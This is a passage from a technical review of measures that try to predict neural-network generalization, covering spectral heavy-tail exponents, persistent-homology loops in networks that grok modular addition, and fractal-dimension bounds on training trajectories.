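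The shape of the matrix also affects α. Hu, Goel and colleagues point out in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) that a random matrix has a narrower spectrum when it is far from square. With suitable scaling, the squared singular values of a large square random matrix range from 0 to 4, while those of a 512-by-100 matrix range from about 0.31 to 2.08. A well-trained final layer of that shape can therefore look undertrained. Hu and colleagues correct for this by cutting every layer's matrix into pieces with the same proportions and pooling the pieces' singular values.

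Hu and colleagues used the corrected exponents to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a language model. When they removed 80 percent of the weights of LLaMA-7B, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 96.0 to 79.4. Because this result concerns layers within one network, it does not show that α can rank different networks by how well they generalize.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, extended their earlier experiments on digit classifiers to larger pretrained models. They replaced one layer at a time with random weights and compared the layer's new α with the model's performance. The average rank correlations were 0.006 for the image classifier ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer, and −0.038 and −0.134 for two sizes of the language model GPT-2. Many transformer layers could be randomised with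 little loss of performance, even though this moved their α far outside the supposedly good range.

Ordinary training does not replace single layers with random weights, so α could fail this test and still rank normally trained networks. In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of digit classifiers and trained only the singular vectors, U and V. Networks with α held between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20 reached similar accuracies, about 90 percent in the highest range. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 96.8 percent, so fixing the singular values reduced accuracy, but the singular vectors could store most of what these networks needed to learn.

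They also found that the starting weights partly determine the final α, which may help explain why so many trained networks fall within the good range. The spectrum is still relevant, however, because networks failed to generalize when a few singular values dominated each layer at the start, which put α between 1 and 3.

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) suggests why heavy tails are unreliable on their own. In the simple networks it studies, a heavy tail improved generalization only when its directions matched the features the task required, and the singular values do not contain those directions. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) gives an example from language models, where replacing a standard normalisation step with a bounded function raised the share of layers with α below 6 from 63.6 to 92.2 percent but made the validation loss 27.9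 percent worse.

### A recent defence

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to give spectral predictors a firmer statistical basis. They derive a score called the free energy, which requires only the singular values of the final layer. The derivation assumes a regression problem and a network that fits its training data exactly. With the standard choice of its one adjustable parameter, the score is a constant plus

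½ ln(arithmetic mean of the λ values / geometric mean of the λ values)

Lower scores should go with better models. The second term is zero when all the singular values are equal and grows as they become more unequal. For squared singular values of 7 and 1, it is about 0.21. This is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that heavier tails are better. The full theory has an optimal tail heaviness.

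The free energy had a rank correlation of −0.71 with test accuracy across a large collection of image classifiers, and did much better than the older heavy-tailed measures on these models. It showed no correlation for vision transformers or for models with dropout before the final layer. The correlations for two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5, were −0.66 and −0.77. Neither is significant at the 5 percent level, because each family contained only six models and a rank correlation across six models must reach 0.886 in absolute value. The models also ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters in Pythia and from 2 to 397 billion in Qwen3.5. Larger language models usually score higher, so the comparison needs a control for size.

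Wilson and colleagues also tracked the score as two image classifiers trained and found that it correlated with test error at 0.927 and 0.984. For these runs they set the adjustable parameter using the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error. The standard way of setting it, which needs no test data, gave poor correlations, so the score cannot yet replace a validation set for deciding when to stop training such networks.

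## Loops in the embedding matrix when a network learns modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition are a better test case than image classifiers for whether loops matter to what a network computes. A loop among an image classifier's neurons has no agreed meaning, but researchers have worked out in detail how some modular addition networks use circles to compute their answers.

### Grokking and the circle

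Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 when p is 12. Researchers train a network on some of the p² possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that test accuracy on small tasks of this kind can rise from chance to perfect long after the network has fitted its training data. They called this grokking. Because training accuracy is already near 100 percent, the generalization gap shrinks as test accuracy rises.

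Before training, the network's weights don't encode how numbers relate to each other. Each number from 0 to p − 1 has its own row of adjustable weights, called its embedding, and the rows together form the embedding matrix. The rows can also be treated as a cloud of p points.

A circle is a natural arrangement for these points. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Angles wrap around in the same way as modular sums, so adding two numbers means adding their angles:

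cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network can then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). For a prime p, this score reaches 1 only at the correct answer. With a single frequency the margin is very small, since the closest wrong answers score 0.998 when p = 113. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin, because different wrong answers come close at different frequencies.

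Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small transformer. The embedding matrix had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of those. Removing those five frequencies from the output scores reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent.

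### Longer loops as test accuracy rises

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) measured H1 in the embedding matrix throughout training. They used a two-layer transformer and a multilayer perceptron with three fully connected hidden layers. Both networks had 128 embedding weights per number. For the primes 113, 149 and 197, they trained on 20, 25 or 30 percent of the pairs, with five random seeds for each combination. They centred and normalised the embedding rows before computing each persistence diagram.

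The table shows approximate values for p = 197, before and after test accuracy rose.

| Network | Longest H1 lifetime, before | Longest H1 lifetime, after | Total H1 persistence, before | Total H1 persistence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.08 | 0.20–0.25 | 20 | 30–50 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.08 | 0.29–0.35 | 20 | 30–70 |

The longest lifetime also rose for the other two primes.

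Total persistence depends little on the main ring. If no loop lasts longer than 0.25, a total of 30 requires at least 120 loops, so the longest one contributes less than 1 percent. The many shorter loops may come from the symmetry of the solution. In an ideal embedding, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference. Adding the same constant to every number in a small loop therefore gives another loop of the same size, so a small loop can have up to 197 such copies.

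The longest loop is also far from a clean circle. For 197 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the lifetime would be about 1.71, or 0.85 if the circle had a diameter of 1. The difference is probably because the embedding combines several frequencies. Each number then has a position on several circles, and two numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another, so the ring closes later.

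Changes in the loop's persistence did not precede generalization. In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before persistence did, and in the perceptron the two changed nearly simultaneously. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss when the network uses only its key frequencies, and this loss began to fall before the test loss did. But that measure requires knowing the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

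### Less data, wrong labels and handwritten digits

The transformer grokked later when it trained on a smaller share of the pairs. Its test accuracy rose around steps 15,000 to 20,000 with 30 percent of the pairs and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 with 20 percent. The loop appeared correspondingly later, so it does not simply develop after a fixed number of training steps.

Tang and colleagues also permuted a share of the training labels at random. The transformer, trained on 30 percent of the pairs, still grokked when they permuted up to 10 percent of the labels. At 20 percent and above, it memorized the training set but did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the change in topology faded too. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, over the course of training, between test accuracy and three measures of the transformer's embedding matrix.

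| Labels permuted (%) | Longest H1 lifetime | Total H1 persistence | Total H0 persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.14 | −0.91 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The low correlations at 20 percent are weaker evidence than they seem, because test accuracy stayed poor in those runs and so varied little. The more informative result is that long training and a good fit to the training data did not produce the loop by themselves.

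The high correlations also call for caution. When test accuracy makes one large jump, anything that changes at about the same time will correlate with it. Total H0 persistence, which does not record loops, correlated about as strongly as the longest loop, or more strongly. The correlations also compare checkpoints within a run, so they do not show that loop lifetimes can rank separately trained networks by their generalization gap.

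In the perceptron, the correlation between test accuracy and the longest loop persisted with more wrong labels. In the third hidden layer, it was 0.76 with correct labels and still 0.56 with half of them permuted. It disappeared when all the labels were permuted.

The results were much less clear on MNIST digits, where the longest loop in the first hidden layer's activations grew slowly, without a sharp transition. Total H1 persistence peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined. Digit images have no simple cyclic order, so these results are consistent with the view that the loop in modular addition reflects the task. They also mean that a long loop is not a general sign of good generalization.

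### Weight norm and singular values

Tang and colleagues normalised the point cloud, so larger embedding weights alone cannot lengthen the loops. The weight norm could still be a confounder if it causes both the loops and the improvement in test accuracy.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking in terms of the weight norm. Training loss plotted against this norm typically looks like an L, and test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data but do badly on new data until its norm shrinks into the range where test loss is low. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

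In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of squared weights fell sharply as test loss dropped. The weight norm might therefore track test accuracy as closely as the loop does, but Tang and colleagues did not report it. Their experiments with less data and permuted labels do not separate the two measures, because changes that delay or prevent grokking may also delay or prevent the fall in norm. The MNIST experiment varied the initial scale of the weights, but on a task without a clear loop. A better control would compare modular-addition networks that have the same norm but different test accuracy.

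The most relevant evidence on the norm comes from measurements of Fourier content. In another paper titled *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how strongly the embedding concentrates on a few frequencies. This concentration rose sharply even without weight decay, although weight decay increased its final level. Shuffling the trained weights removed the concentration, so it depends on how the weights are arranged. They also found that the longest H1 lifetime rose sharply during grokking, well above the level for a random point cloud, but they did not repeat the weight-decay and shuffling checks for the loop.

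Tang and colleagues compared the loop with Fourier analysis in one training run. The embedding concentrated on a few frequencies during training, and the accuracy obtained from those frequencies closely followed test accuracy. This supports the interpretation of the loop but also shows that Fourier analysis, an existing method, detects the same change.

An ideal embedding with five frequencies has only ten nonzero singular values, one for each cosine and sine, so its effective rank is low. Zhang and colleagues found that the stable rank, a related measure, fell at the grokking point. Tang and colleagues found a similar compression in the transformer's second-layer activations. The activations' local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions nearby points spread in, rose to 20–25 during memorisation and then fell to about 5.

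Neither study tested whether the loop adds information beyond the singular values, which matters because flattening a cloud of points can create loops by itself. If 197 points are scattered at random around the centre of a plane and each is scaled to length 1, they form a ring with a lifetime of roughly 1.5, even though their order is meaningless. The effect should be weaker in trained embeddings, which usually spread over more than two dimensions. Comparing them with random clouds that have the same singular values would show how much of the loop this effect explains.

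### Is the loop part of the computation?

Of the weight summaries discussed so far, the longest loop has the best evidence that it reflects what a network computes, because it matches a mechanism that researchers established by other means. Experiments on the embedding add to this evidence. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) took two networks trained on addition modulo 59 and kept only the six directions in which the embeddings varied most, which contained three circles. One network then had 100 percent accuracy and the other 91.4 percent. The circles therefore contain nearly all the information these networks need from the embedding.

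A longer H1 lifetime does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, however. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the second network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. A single circle should have a longer H1 lifetime than several circles combined, so this edit probably increased the lifetime, though they did not measure persistence. None of these studies has broken the loop while keeping the norm and singular values fixed, which would test whether the loop itself matters.

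H1 also does not depend on which number belongs to which point. If you shuffle the rows of the embedding matrix, every lifetime stays the same, but the network now uses the wrong row for each number and its answers are mostly wrong. Fourier analysis would detect the damage because it depends on the order of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked the order separately and found that the correlation between the numbers and their positions around the ring approached 1.

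Persistent homology ignores the order of the numbers, which could be useful when nobody knows what the cycle is. Multiplication modulo a prime, for example, also has a cyclic structure, but the numbers follow a different order, so a standard Fourier analysis may miss it unless the researcher rearranges them first. Modular addition cannot demonstrate this advantage, because researchers already knew to look for a circle and Fourier analysis also identifies its frequencies.

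Some networks may generalize without a clear loop. Zhong and colleagues used a strict criterion for circular embeddings, and only 34.31 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 percent validation accuracy met it. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. A line would not produce a long H1 lifetime, but some of the curves might if they are closed.

The loop also doesn't show how the network uses the circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that start from the same circular embedding. The "Clock" multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, as in the identity above. The "Pizza" averages the two embedding vectors and computes the answer from the position of their midpoint inside the circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks divide this way, and report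 that both architectures learn nearly the same representations. The dispute cannot be settled from the embedding loop, because the two algorithms differ only in later layers.

### Falling persistence in the activations

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite result in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*. They trained 12 two-layer transformers on addition or multiplication modulo 97 or 113 and measured the total H1 persistence of the activations for 300 test inputs. Total persistence fell during grokking in 10 runs and rose slightly in the other two.

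One study measured the cloud of embeddings, which has one point for each number, and the other measured the cloud of activations, which has one point for each pair of numbers. As a network learns to add, pairs with the same sum may move together, which can remove many small loops. The shape also changes from layer to layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the circular embeddings typically become a filled disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in the first hidden layer, and that the output scores again lie roughly on a circle. A disc has no loops, a torus has two independent ones and a circle has one.

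Scaling can reverse the result even when the object is the same. Sun and colleagues did not normalise the activations, so their totals also depend on the scale of the point cloud. If the normalised total persistence rises by 50 percent while the activations shrink to half their size, the unnormalised total falls by 25 percent.

The closest comparison between the two studies suggests that their results may differ because of scaling. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between total H1 persistence and test accuracy for the normalised second-layer activations of their transformer, whereas Sun and colleagues usually saw the total fall. The networks and training settings also differed, and Sun and colleagues have not shown that their decrease remains after normalisation.

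However, scaling cannot explain every decrease. Tang and colleagues normalised the point cloud, but in the perceptron's third hidden layer with p = 149, total H1 persistence still fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10 while the longest lifetime rose. Many short loops disappeared as one long loop grew, so the sign of the change depended on whether they measured total persistence or the longest lifetime.

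## The persistent-homology dimension of a training trajectory

Unlike the topological measures discussed so far, summaries of the training trajectory have theoretical support. Theorems bound the largest generalization gap of any network along the trajectory, and the bound increases with the trajectory's fractal dimension.

### Covering the set that training visits

Suppose you fix 1,000 networks before looking at any data, and then measure the error of each on 50,000 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error of any one network is very unlikely to be far from its true risk. A union bound adds the small probabilities of a large gap over all the networks, and shows that, with 95 percent probability, every measured error is within about 1.0 percentage point of the true risk. For a million networks the limit is only 1.3 points, because the number of networks enters the bound through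 its logarithm.

The weights of a network can take infinitely many values, so this argument needs a way to count them. The covering number N_δ of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain it. A line segment of length 1 needs a number of balls proportional to 1/δ, and a square needs a number proportional to 1/δ². The box-counting dimension D is the exponent in this growth:

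D = limit of log N_δ / log(1/δ) as δ shrinks to 0

If the ratio does not converge, the theorems use its upper limit. D need not be a whole number. For example, the Cantor set is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. For every k, it fits into 2^k pieces of length 3^(−k), so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

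A network with d weights has a d-dimensional weight space, and d may be in the millions. The weights that training visits could form a set of dimension 2 or 3, so a generalization bound that covers only this set can be far tighter.

### From a covering to a bound

Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a bound. Here the gap is the difference between the average loss on n training examples and the expected loss on new ones, and no single loss exceeds B. For a set of weights chosen before seeing the data, the proof has four steps:

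1. Cover the set with balls of radius δ and keep only their centres.
2. Assume that the loss is Lipschitz, which means that moving the weights by a distance δ changes the loss on any example by at most Lδ, for some constant L. The training loss and the expected loss then both change by at most Lδ, so every network's gap is within 2Lδ of the gap at some centre.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the centres. The probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most 2N_δ exp(−2nε²/B²).
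4. Choose δ = 1/(L√n), which reduces the error from the second step to 2/√n, and use the dimension to replace log N_δ with a multiple of D log(nL²).

For large enough n, it follows that with probability at least 1 − γ

largest gap ≤ B √((2D log(nL²) + log(1/γ)) / n)

With 50,000 examples, B = L = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.037 for a set of dimension 3. The smallest network that Şimşekli and colleagues trained has 1.3 million weights. Using that number as the dimension D gives a bound of about 24, which is useless, since the gap cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how large n must be for the bound to hold.

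### The mutual-information term

The union bound requires a set that does not depend on the training sample, but a training trajectory does depend on it. Theorems about trajectories therefore need an extra term. Leroux and colleagues show that nearly all of these bounds have the same form, which for a fractal dimension is roughly

largest gap ≲ B √((D log n + I + log(1/γ)) / n)

I is the total mutual information between the sample S and the trajectory W. A sample can be paired with the trajectory produced by training on it, or with one produced by training on another sample drawn independently. I is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event is more probable under the first pairing than under the second. A bad event with probability p under the second pairing therefore has probability at most e^I · p under the first. Compensating for the factor e^I adds I to log(1/γ).

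The term I can grow in proportion to n. If every training example has a random binary label and all n labels can be recovered from the final weights, then I is at least n log 2. Dividing by n leaves at least 0.69 under the square root, however large the sample. If a network has memorised its data and its weights have stopped changing, its trajectory has dimension 0 over the last steps, but its gap may still be large. A low dimension therefore guarantees a small gap only if I is small too.

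### Three papers and their assumptions

Şimşekli and colleagues studied the dimension of a trajectory indirectly, by modelling stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, as a continuous-time random process with occasional large jumps. The process has a tail index between 0 and 2, which is lower when large jumps are more common and equals 2 for Brownian motion, which has no jumps. In the simplest such processes, the path's dimension equals the tail index, so the theory predicts a smaller generalization gap when large jumps are more common.

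This approach requires a bounded, Lipschitz loss and a process that models training well. The trajectory must also be regular enough for its Hausdorff dimension, which the tail index gives, to equal its box dimension, which the proof uses. The two can differ for irregular sets. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have Hausdorff dimension 0 and box dimension 1, as Adams, Aminian and colleagues (2018) note in *A Fractal Dimension for Measures via Persistent Homology*. Finally, a constant M must limit the dependence between trajectory and sample, as e^I does above, and Şimşekli and colleagues say that this is hard to verify. The current version of their paper corrects a mistake in the published bound for individual trajectories.

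The tail index was tested on convolutional networks with 4 to 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates and four batch sizes. In the plots, the generalization gap is larger where the estimated index is higher. The learning rate divided by the batch size, a much simpler predictor, worked only for the networks with 16 and 19 layers. However, the experiment varied depth along with the training settings, and the 4-layer networks had both the highest indices and the largest gaps. Some estimates also exceeded 2, the maximum the model allows, which the paper attributes to the estimator.

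In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) removed the random-process model and the regularity condition by estimating the box dimension from H0 lifetimes. They still assumed a Lipschitz loss, which was a serious weakness because a deep network's Lipschitz constant typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. In *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) removed that assumption by measuring the distance between networks differently.

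### The PH dimension

The weighted lifetime sum of a finite set of points is

E_α = Σ (lifetime)^α

The sum runs over the finite H0 lifetimes, which are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. E_1 is the total H0 persistence, which was 16 for the five points in the first example. For the same points, E_2 is 9 + 9 + 16 + 36 = 70.

The PH dimension of a set is the threshold value of α above which E_α stays below some fixed limit for every finite set of points chosen from it. For 101 evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1, the 100 lifetimes are all 0.01, so E_0.5 is 10, E_1 is 1 and E_2 is 0.01. Adding more points makes E_0.5 grow without limit but leaves E_1 at 1, which is why the segment has dimension 1. In a unit square, E_1 rises from 11 for a 10-by-10 grid to 101 for a 100-by-100 grid, while E_2 stays close to 1, consistent with the square's dimension of 2.

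In *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension*, Kozma, Lotker and Stupp proved that this threshold equals the upper box dimension in every metric space. One half of the proof shows that E_α is unbounded when α is below the upper box dimension. It takes the centres of as many disjoint balls of radius ε as the set can hold. Every edge of their spanning tree is at least ε long, so E_α is at least ε^α times the number of edges, and this product is unbounded as ε shrinks.

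The other half limits the number of long edges. We build the tree one point at a time, always adding the point nearest to the tree so far, and draw a ball of radius ε/3 around each point that joins by an edge longer than ε. These balls cannot overlap, because if two of the points were that close, the later one would have joined by a shorter edge. The box dimension limits how many disjoint balls of this size fit into the set, and therefore how many edges are longer than ε. Grouping the edges by length, with lengths halving from one group to the next, then gives a convergent sum whenever α exceeds the box dimension.

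For loops, the corresponding equality needs extra conditions. For example, *Persistent Homology and the Upper Box Dimension* (2018) proves it for sets in the plane whose box dimension exceeds 1.5.

### Estimating the dimension from lifetimes

If n points spread evenly over a set of dimension D, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/D). There are about n lifetimes of this size, so E_1 grows like n^(1 − 1/D). Birdal and colleagues use this relation to estimate D:

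1. Record the weights at successive steps near the end of training.
2. Draw random subsets of different sizes n and calculate E_1 for each.
3. Fit a straight line to log E_1 against log n and call its slope m.
4. Estimate the dimension as 1/(1 − m).

For other values of α, the estimate is α/(1 − m). (One sentence in the paper has m/(1 − α) instead, which is a slip, since the algorithm and the derivation both give α/(1 − m).)

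For example, if doubling n multiplies E_1 by 1.8, the slope is log 1.8 / log 2, or about 0.848, and the dimension is about 6.6. If the factor is 1.85, the slope is 0.888 and the dimension is about 8.9. Increasing the factor by less than 3 percent therefore raises the dimension by 35 percent.

| Factor by which E_1 grows when n doubles | Slope | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.585 | 2.4 |
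| 1.6 | 0.678 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 | 0.766 | 4.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.848 | 6.6 |
| 1.85 | 0.888 | 8.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.926 | 13.5 |
| 1.95 | 0.963 | 27.4 |

A small error in the slope changes the estimated dimension D by about D² times that error. An error of 0.01 changes an estimate of 3 by about 0.1 and an estimate of 9 by about 0.8. Differences between high estimates should therefore be treated as weak evidence unless they recur across repeated subsamples.

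Multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies E_1 by the same constant, which shifts the fitted line without changing its slope. The estimate therefore does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, unlike total persistence. It does depend on how noisy the training steps are. If the weights drift smoothly in one direction, extra points only subdivide the same path, so E_1 barely changes and the estimate is close to 1. If they scatter randomly in thousands of directions, nearly all distances are similar, so doubling n almost doubles E_1 and the estimate is very high. The learning rate and batch size both affect this noise, which makes them obvious confounders.

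The estimator also measures something slightly different from the quantity in the theorem. The PH dimension depends on the worst possible choice of points, whereas the algorithm uses random ones. Adams and colleagues knew of no way to compute the worst-case version and defined a separate dimension for random samples. Birdal and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound on the dimension, but their inequality limits how fast E_1 can grow for a given D. Sustained fast growth therefore proves that D is high. Guaranteeing a small generalization gap requires proof that D is low, which slow growth in one sample doesn't provide.

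The method works reasonably well on data of known dimension. *Fractal Dimension Estimation with Persistent Homology* (2019) found that the H0 estimate performed about as well as the correlation dimension, a standard measure based on counting close pairs, and better than box counting. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) traces spanning-tree estimators back to the early 1990s and reports that versions based on loops and voids perform much worse. Birdal and colleagues simulated jump processes in 128 dimensions whose true dimensions lay between 1 and 2, where the formula is least sensitive to errors. Their estimates were close but slightly high. They also report good results for random points on spheres.

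### The dimension of a finite list

A training run produces a finite list of weight vectors, and any finite set has box dimension 0 because the number of balls needed to cover it stops growing once each ball contains only one point. Joining successive points with straight lines, as Şimşekli and colleagues do to obtain a continuous path, gives dimension 1, and neither value can distinguish one network from another.

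Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge that the true dimension of their list is 0. They treat the list as an approximation to a full trajectory, and argue that this is reasonable because the definition of the PH dimension uses only finite subsets. But the definition covers subsets of every size, while the estimate uses a limited range. An estimate of 3.5 from subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 points is therefore not the D in the theorem, though it is a legitimate statistic of the trajectory that describes how the distances between neighbours shrink as the subsets grow over that range.

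The idealised process behind the 2020 bound does not explain the estimates either. Its trajectories have a dimension of at most 2, but Birdal and colleagues report values between 3.1 and 4.2 for one small network. Either the process is a poor model of that training, or the estimator measures something other than the dimension of the process.

For a finite list, the union bound from the start of this section limits the gap without any geometry. For 5,000 iterates, 50,000 examples and 95 percent probability, the limit is about 1.1 percentage points plus the effect of the mutual-information term, I. This is lower than the 3.7 points that a dimension of 3 gave. Real gaps are often much larger. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found a gap of about 14 points for an image classifier trained on true labels. For the union bound to allow a gap of that size as a routine outcome, the mutual-information term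 would have to be at least about 1,950, while the logarithm that counts the iterates is about 12. Dependence on the training sample therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap, and the dimension does not measure that dependence.

According to Leroux and colleagues, nobody has a usable limit on I for ordinary stochastic gradient descent or Adam. They describe an alternative from *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), which replaces I with a stability assumption, a limit β on how much the losses along the trajectory can change when one training example changes. If β shrinks like 1/n, the new bound shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). The bound applies to the average gap over training runs. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) addresses the finite-list problem by studying the attractor, the set to which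 training would settle in the long run. Its bounds, some with a mutual-information term and some without, use a "sharpness dimension", which compares the directions in which training expands small differences with those in which it contracts them. Other recent bounds apply to finite trajectories and use E_α itself.

### Birdal's experiments

The theorems can't guarantee a small generalization gap from the dimension alone, so experiments have to show how well it predicts generalization. Birdal and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers, a 9-layer convolutional network and AlexNet, a larger convolutional classifier, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and several batch sizes. They estimated the dimension from the last 1,000 iterates for AlexNet and the last 200 for the other networks.

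Networks with a lower PH dimension tended to have higher test accuracy and a smaller generalization gap. For AlexNet, the pattern also appeared with the optimizers RMSProp and Adam. The weights of low-dimensional runs formed distinct clusters, as if training stayed in one region for a while and then jumped to another. The suspected cause is heavy-tailed noise, but this is unproven.

They report Kendall's τ between dimension and generalization gap only for AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent. It was 0.933 for a batch size of 64, 0.357 for 100 and 0.733 for 128. The average p-value was 0.016, so the relation is unlikely to be pure chance, but its strength varies widely between similar batch sizes. Each τ compares runs with the same batch size but different learning rates, so a measure that only tracked the learning rate might have scored just as well.

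### The dimension as a regulariser

A stronger test is to change the dimension and see whether accuracy changes too. Birdal and colleagues added the estimated dimension of a sliding window of recent iterates to the training loss, so that training would reduce both. They could do this because the lifetimes and the fitted slope are differentiable with respect to the current weights. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with 10 runs per setting.

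| Learning rate | Dimension without the extra term | Dimension with the extra term | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.0025 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.0075 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 4.20 | 3.75 | 0.45 |

Test accuracy was higher with the extra term, especially where ordinary training did poorly. The difference was statistically significant at every learning rate except 0.01, where the dimension fell most. If the lower dimension caused the improvement, the effect should be clearest at that rate.

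The experiment does not compare the new term with a simpler penalty on the same iterates, such as one on the length of recent steps. The new term could have helped by changing how the weights moved, with the lower dimension as a side effect. In the table, the dimension also rises steadily with the learning rate, even without the new term.

### Measuring distance by losses

Like other weight summaries, the Euclidean distance between weight vectors changes under the rescaling of rectified linear units. Dupuis and colleagues replace it with a loss-based distance, the average difference between two networks' losses on the n training examples z_1 to z_n:

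ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, z_i) − ℓ(w′, z_i)|

Here ℓ(w, z_i) is the loss of the network with weights w on example z_i. If one network has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on three examples and another has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17.

Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every example, so the distance ρ between them is 0. Rescaling a neuron in a recorded network, or swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections, therefore leaves that network's distance from every other network unchanged. Because ρ can be 0 for different points, it is a pseudometric. Networks at distance 0 from each other add only lifetimes of 0, and Dupuis and colleagues proved that the PH dimension still equals the box dimension in this case.

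The distance between two networks depends only on their training losses. It can therefore be 0 even if the networks disagree completely on new images, or if they give the correct class the same probability but favour different wrong classes. Rescaling the recorded networks does not change the dimension, but training from a rescaled starting point may follow a different path and produce a different dimension.

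The new distance ρ makes the Lipschitz assumption unnecessary for the training loss, because the average training losses of two networks differ by at most the ρ-distance between them. The expected loss on new data is harder to control. Dupuis and colleagues divide the trajectory into about √n bands with similar expected loss and cover each band separately, so that the expected loss varies by only about B/√n within a band. The mutual-information term becomes more complicated, because the coverings now depend on the sample through both the trajectory and the distance. An additional stability assumption restores the simpler term, but the bound may then shrink more slowly with n.

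### Experiments with the loss-based distance

Dupuis and colleagues compared the two distances on fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers and on AlexNet. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and predicting California house prices, a regression problem. They trained each network with six learning rates and six batch sizes, using 10 random seeds for the fully connected networks, then recorded 5,000 further steps. For classification, they trained until the network fitted every training example, so differences in training accuracy could not explain the results.

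The table gives Spearman's correlation between dimension and gap. It also gives a grouped Kendall coefficient, based on the single-setting comparisons described earlier.

| Network and task | Spearman, Euclidean distance | Spearman, loss-based distance | Grouped Kendall, Euclidean distance | Grouped Kendall, loss-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
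| 7 layers, house prices | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The loss-based distance gave higher correlations in every row, most clearly for the 7-layer network on house prices. On the classification tasks, the gains in the grouped coefficient were small. For these tasks, the generalization gap is the difference between training and test accuracy, but the distance uses cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. If the distance used classification errors, all distances would be 0 once a network fit its training data perfectly. When the researchers also measured the gap by cross-entropy, the advantage disappeared for the 5-layer network on MNIST, where the Spearman correlation was 0.76 with Euclidean distance and 0.73 with the loss-based distance.

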